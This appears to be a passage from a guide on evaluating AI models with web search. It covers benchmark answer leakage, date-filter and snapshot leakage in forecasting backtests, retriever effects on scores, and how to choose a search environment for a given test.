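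Marking every affected answer wrong can deny a system credit for questions it can answer without the leaked pages. On BrowseComp, the improved check flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got 8 right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports 5 out of 11. Marking all 22 answers wrong would have removed credit for those 13. Rerunning the questions takes more compute but gives a fairer score.

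Restricting search to a few trusted sources doesn't guarantee that it won't return the test's answers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues found leakage in most cases, though they report the rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another. An agent that finds the original abstract may be doing good research, so not all of this leakage would count as contamination in an entity test.

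An evaluator running an entity test can block known copies of the question set with little risk. Blocking whole sites is riskier because GitHub, for example, may have the best information about a small software company. Having the model search a stored copy of the web gives the evaluator more control over what it can find.

### Keeping questions private

Keeping questions private avoids public copies, but this is harder when the model can search, because it turns each question into search terms and sends them to a search engine. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a post by Anthropic, some shopping sites create permanent pages from search queries even when they have no matching products. In the post's example, the site builds the page's address from the words of the query. Such a page can show later agents what earlier ones were looking for, though it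 doesn't give the answer.

The model's provider also receives the questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 because the provider required data retention. Evaluators with private questions should therefore check the retention terms of both the model and the search service. In a privacy audit, the questions may contain personal details, which is another reason not to publish them.

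A private set can also help measure how much a public one has leaked. The evaluator writes unpublished questions that match the public ones in entity, kind of fact and difficulty, and compares scores on the two sets. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, used a similar design for software tasks. They matched each task from a public test to another bug fix of similar date and size from the same project, and asked models without search which files each fix had changed.

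In 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 got 71% of the test's tasks and 61% of the matched tasks right. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap ran from −3 to 23 points, so the result is inconclusive. The matched tasks were public too, and the model may have learned some of them, which would shrink the gap. New private questions about Halvorsen would avoid that problem, but an evaluator would still need several hundred pairs to detect a modest effect.

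### Publishing search logs

Without a log of searches and visited pages, an outsider can't tell whether an answer came from Halvorsen's website or from the answer key. Yang, Qin and colleagues record missing evidence as "unknown", not as a sign that a test is clean. They examined nine test setups and, in every one, could not rule out exposure in training, retrieval during the test, or leaks through the test software.

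Their audit also shows why being able to find an answer is weak evidence that a model used it. They ran 40 searches on 20 tasks from the software test, and 35 returned a page linked to the task. Seven led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. But they confirmed no case of an agent retrieving a solution in the setups they audited. They did confirm leaks through the test software in four of the nine setups, and no web blocklist would have stopped those leaks.

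A complete log is also a copy of the test, because it contains the questions, the model's answers and often the pages that support them. Han and colleagues warn that sharing logs can spread test data, though they published their own in full so that others could check their results. While an entity test is still in use, it is safer to publish only the web addresses the model visited and the number of affected questions, and to let an independent auditor read the rest. An address can contain a question's wording, so the evaluator should check the list before publishing it. After retiring the questions, the evaluator can publish the full logs.

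## Live web, dated search or stored copy

Suppose that in December 2026 an evaluator wants to know what a model with search could have found out about Halvorsen Marine Pumps in March 2025, just before the firm moved its head office. The live web is unsuitable because the firm's contact page now gives the new address. The evaluator could instead tell a search engine to return only pages from before April 2025. They could also use a frozen snapshot, which is a stored copy of web pages as they stood at a fixed date, or have the model search only a set of documents they have chosen.

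| Search environment | Realism | Repeatability | Control over the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | high, with the pages and search engine that users meet | poor, because pages and rankings change | little | search fees and checking the logs |
| Live search with a date limit | fairly high, but with today's versions of old pages | poor, unless the evaluator saves the results | less than the date limit suggests | checking every result with a second model |
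| Frozen snapshot | medium, with wide coverage but no new pages and often a different search engine | good, if the provider changes neither the copy nor the ranking | good for dates, limited for content | renting or building the copy |
| Fixed document collection | low, because it covers a tiny part of the web | very good | very good | finding and checking the documents |

### How much a date filter lets through

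Date filters matter most in backtests of forecasting, where a page that reports the outcome spoils the test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with 393 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the researchers collected about 100 pages that the filter let through as older than the question. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

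| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the date limit. On Google the share was 46% for limits in 2021 and 27% for limits in 2025, presumably because the newer pages had less time to change. A limit set only a few months back should therefore produce fewer leaks, but still many.

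The figures in the table are less certain than the share of pages, because one bad page in a hundred is enough to count a question as affected. Two people graded 134 pages, and the model's grades matched theirs exactly 76% of the time when grades 0 and 1 were counted as the same. That check is too small to rule out rare false alarms. If the model wrongly gave the top grade to one clean page in 500, about 18% of the questions with no leak would appear to have one.

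### What leaked pages do to a forecast

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages for 93 yes/no questions from 2025, which was after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
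|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only clean pages | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Only pages with major leaks or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the mean score was 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. With leaky pages, it improved to about 0.11 (lower is better). On the median question, the model gave what actually happened a probability of about 68% with clean pages and 88% with leaky ones.

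This is close to a worst case. El Lahib and colleagues used only questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, and the model read the leaky pages without the clean ones that would normally accompany them. The grading model also had access to the outcomes, so it may have given high grades to some pages that suggested the right answer without revealing it. An ordinary forecaster that reads ten of the hundred pages would often miss the two or three that reveal the answer, unless the search engine ranks them near the top.

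### How later facts get into old pages

The simplest way for later information to get past a date filter is through an update to an old page. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter returned a missile-launch database from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Halvorsen's contact page would cause the same problem, because it is an old page that now lists a new address.

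Later facts can also appear around an old article. For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 news article whose text contained nothing new, but the website listed related articles beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes a page's stated date is wrong. A page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Software that compares the stated date with the cutoff date would let the page through.

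Leaks are hardest to catch when a missing fact reveals the answer. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the filter returned a CNN timeline of conflict between them from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war in that period, so a model could infer the answer even though no single sentence gave it away. El Lahib and colleagues never gave such pages the top grade, because a timeline can leave things out for other reasons.

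All of these problems can affect an entity test. Han and colleagues used a date limit to keep copies of their tests out of the search results, but the limit might not have excluded an old page if someone had later added the questions to it.

### Filtering in layers

Since no single filter is reliable, newer forecasting systems combine several. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one with four:

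1. The search engine, Brave, returns only pages dated before the limit.
2. A language model reads each result and drops it if its content is from after the limit.
3. Tools that fetch other data, such as share prices or old versions of Wikipedia pages, return nothing from after the limit.
4. A blocklist stops the forecaster from opening sites that publish the outcomes, such as prediction markets.

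Murphy tested the second layer, a content filter, by having a different model recheck 2,272 search results that had already passed Brave's date filter. The model judged that 341 of them (15%) contained later information. The content filter had caught 320 of these and missed 21, so leaks made up 1.5% of the results that the forecaster read. The filter had also dropped 577 of the clean results (about 30%), including a page on the usual weather in Dijon, because it mentioned June 2025.

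Measuring leakage per search result can make it look rarer than it is. The 21 missed leaks affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the forecaster had searched the web, or 18%. No person checked the second model's verdicts, and at least one was a false alarm. The model flagged a page about Ethiopia because it contained a link with a later date in its title.

The third layer also has a gap, because statistical agencies and companies revise old figures, and a date limit doesn't restore the ones people saw at the time. If Halvorsen restated its 2024 revenue in 2026, a tool that returns "revenue for 2024" would leak the correction.

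#### OracleProto

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on 300 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about events from March to September 2026. The model being tested writes its own searches, but the software adds the date limit, so the model can't change it. A smaller model then checks each result against the date limit. It is not given the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the right outcome. It removes anything doubtful, including schedules and speculation about later events.

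Four models answered the questions under three conditions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Filtered search raised every model's score by 11 to 19 points in OracleProto, but clean pages did not improve the forecasts in El Lahib and colleagues' study. The cutoff dates may explain the difference. OracleProto allows pages up to the day before the recorded outcome, when the news often suggests what will happen, while El Lahib and colleagues stopped at the day the question opened.

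Removing the content filter raised the scores by another 13 to 16 points. Leakage may not explain all of that gain, because the filter kept only 40–43% of the results and some of what it dropped was legitimate evidence. In one case, it removed a page from September 2025 for being later than April 2026. An extra condition that drops the same share of results at random would help to separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of removing leaks.

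#### What the 1.37% covers

Ma and colleagues then drew a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter in their main test. GPT-6.1 Sol marked 137 of them (1.37%) as containing facts from after the limit. Human reviewers confirmed all 137. They also checked 1,000 of the results the model had marked as clean and found no leaks.

This is a stronger check than Murphy's because people verified it. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean up to 30 more leaks in the sample and a total of about 1.7%. The figure is also a rate per result, and the four models in the comparison had about seven filtered results to read per attempt. If leaks were spread evenly, about 9% of attempts would include at least one.

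The audit counted only stated facts dated after the last permitted day as leaks. It would miss a timeline that implies, by omission, that no war happened, and it would also miss a report published on the last permitted day. For example, one question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and had a recorded outcome date of June 8. A race report from June 7 named all three, but under the audit's rules it wasn't a leak. GPT-5.3 Codex read the answer in that report in one setting and was right in all three attempts, but in another setting it didn't search and was wrong every time.

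Checking every result takes many requests but not much money. OracleProto recorded about four filter requests for every request to a forecasting model, but the filter's tokens cost $114, compared with $775 for the forecasting models.

### Searching a frozen snapshot

A snapshot avoids most of these problems, because the stored text can't change after the snapshot date. Cole and colleagues used one from the search company Exa, dated October 1, 2026, for their engineering tasks. When a model opens a page, the service returns the text it had stored by that date. If it has none, it doesn't fetch the live page instead. The snapshot also predates the publication of the tasks, so a search can't return their answers.

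They report three checks of the service:

- **Later objects.** Searches returned none of 1,100 objects created after the date limit in use. This shows that new items stay out, but not that old pages are free of new text.
- **Content.** An audit of 600 search sessions found later or undatable content in four of them, three in 300 sessions about research papers and one in 300 about code libraries.
- **Forecasts.** A model predicted the outcomes of 150 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Using the snapshot, it did about as well as the market price on the date of the limit. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score.

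The forecasting check is useful because it could catch leaks that nobody thought to look for. It isn't conclusive, since a small leak could help a model that would normally do worse than the market to match it. The 0.052 is probably a better guide than the drop from 0.24 to 0.11 to what a date filter does in ordinary use, because in that case the model wasn't given only leaky pages.

With a snapshot, the evaluator also has to mark answers by what was true on the date of the copy. A question about who currently runs Halvorsen should state that date, so that the model isn't penalised for naming someone appointed later. Some pages will be missing from the snapshot too. If the crawler never visited a small firm's website, the model can't find facts that any customer could have found there.

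#### The ranking can leak too

A search engine may rank old pages using newer information. Suppose that in March 2025 Halvorsen and two rivals were bidding for a large order, and the evaluator asks a model to predict the winner from a snapshot of that month. Halvorsen won, and hundreds of sites have since linked to its website. A search engine that uses those links will rank Halvorsen's old pages above its rivals'. None of the pages mentions the result, but the model may pick Halvorsen because it sees far more about it.

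Cole and colleagues found signs of this in their snapshot. When they compared matched pairs, the snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent only after the date limit, about as much as live search does. El Lahib and colleagues point out the same risk in a system from the company FutureSearch, which uses live Google results to rank pages but shows the model only stored copies.

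A retriever is the software that picks documents for a search, and a simple one reduces the problem. BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the search, giving more weight to rare words, so later links and clicks don't affect the ranking. Newer retrievers compare meanings with a trained model, which may have learned later facts. The order of the results matters little for a plain question, such as where Halvorsen had its head office in March 2025, as long as the right page is among them. It matters much more when the language model has to predict an outcome or choose between candidates.

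### Separating the retriever from the model

When a model searching the live web gives a wrong answer, the evaluator often can't tell whether the search engine failed to return the right page or the model failed to use it. Chen, Ma and colleagues built *BrowseComp-Plus* to separate these failures, using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that supported each clue and looking for replacements where something was missing. The researchers also split each question into about seven simpler searches, ran them on Google and added the results as distractors. Each question has about 6 supporting documents, of which about 3 contain the answer, and 76 distractors.

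Every model could then search the same documents with the same retriever. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models, which are all from 2025 and now well behind the best. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a retriever that compares meanings.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
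| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Changing only the retriever more than doubled the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by about 4 points with BM25 but lost to it by about 7 with the better retriever. Two evaluators using different search engines could therefore disagree about which model searches better even if both measured correctly.

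Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question directly, and it answered 93.5% correctly. Most of its failures with search therefore came from not finding the documents or not picking them out from the distractors, rather than from misunderstanding them. The result also shows that the collection contains what a model needs to answer nearly all the questions.

A fixed collection doesn't control what is in the weights. GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions with no documents. Chen and colleagues think it may have trained on BrowseComp, though broad knowledge could also explain some of those answers. When building the collection, they dropped 124 questions because o3, an OpenAI model, produced no usable evidence and 137 because they couldn't download a page, so the remaining questions favour facts that o3 could find on pages that are easy to copy.

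Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, add more control by choosing the documents that come with each question. Giving a model all the evidence tests how well it reads, while giving it only part of the evidence and a search tool tests whether it notices that something is missing. Some models answered too soon, while others searched a great deal but couldn't find or combine what they needed. An accuracy score alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of failure.

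Each of their false documents has to differ from the true source on a point the question specifies, such as the date or the publisher. For Halvorsen, the evaluator could ask for the head office as of May 2025 and include a trade directory from 2024. A careful reader can reject the directory as out of date, so a model that repeats its address has made a real mistake.

### The case for realism

A controlled test may leave out the part of a product that fails. Kale's four models did much better on recent facts when given a summary of Google results than when using their own search, so a test that supplied the summary would have missed a weakness that affects customers.

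Models may also behave differently without their usual tools. In the main runs of BrowseComp-Plus, a model saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. This is weak evidence that models depend on their usual tools, because the added tool also gave the model more text. Chen and colleagues leave open how well a model trained with one retriever adapts to another. Until someone tests this directly, a low score in an unfamiliar environment could reflect the environment as much as the model.

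Fixed collections also lack some of the web's harder formats. BrowseComp-Plus has no interactive pages or video and leaves out PDFs that its software couldn't read. A small manufacturer may publish its catalogue only as a PDF, and BrowseComp-Plus wouldn't measure a model's ability to open that file on the live web.

### The case for control

The search environment can matter more than the model. In OracleProto's main test, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were 11 points apart. Removing the content filter changed scores by more than that for all four models in the comparison. A published score for a model with search means little unless the evaluator describes what the model could search.

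The result of a realistic test is also hard to explain or repeat. If an assistant's score on Halvorsen is lower in December than in June, the model or the search engine may have changed, or the firm may have redesigned its website. Only a controlled test lets the evaluator remove a page or alter a fact and see how that affects the answer.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by saving every search and its results during a live test. Ma and colleagues reused such records to run their comparison. If a model repeated an old search, it got the saved results. If it wrote a new one, the software returned the five saved results with the most similar wording. This makes a live test partly repeatable with little extra work, although a new search can only return results that earlier searches found.

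### Choosing an environment for three tests

Suppose Ingrid Halvorsen wants a privacy audit to find out whether strangers can get her home address from a popular assistant. A closed-book test checks what the model knows from its weights. To test what the assistant can look up, the auditor should use the live web and the product's normal settings, because her risk depends on what is online today. A stored copy might still contain a page she has since had removed, or lack one that appeared last week. Keeping it would also create another record of her address.

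A shop choosing between two assistants to answer questions about pumps needs a live test as well. It should ask both the same questions on the same day, check the true answers that day, and repeat the test over several weeks. Limiting the search by date would only make the test less like what customers see. Running a small part of the test on a stored copy each time would help. If the live scores fall while scores on the copy stay level, the cause is probably the web or the search engine, not the model.

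To compare how well two models search, a researcher needs to give both the same fixed collection of documents and the same retriever. Asking the questions without documents shows how much each model already knows, and asking them with all the evidence supplied shows how well it reads. The models' ranking can depend on the retriever, so the researcher should test with at least two retrievers. At the rate students worked on BrowseComp-Plus, checking the evidence for 200 questions about pump makers would take about 80 hours, or less if each answer is on a single page.

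To learn what a model could have found about Halvorsen in March 2025, an evaluator should look for a web snapshot from that month. If no snapshot covers the firm, the next best choice is a search with a date limit and a content filter. The evaluator should then read the results by hand, which is feasible for one company, and report how many questions had a leaked page rather than the share of pages that leaked.
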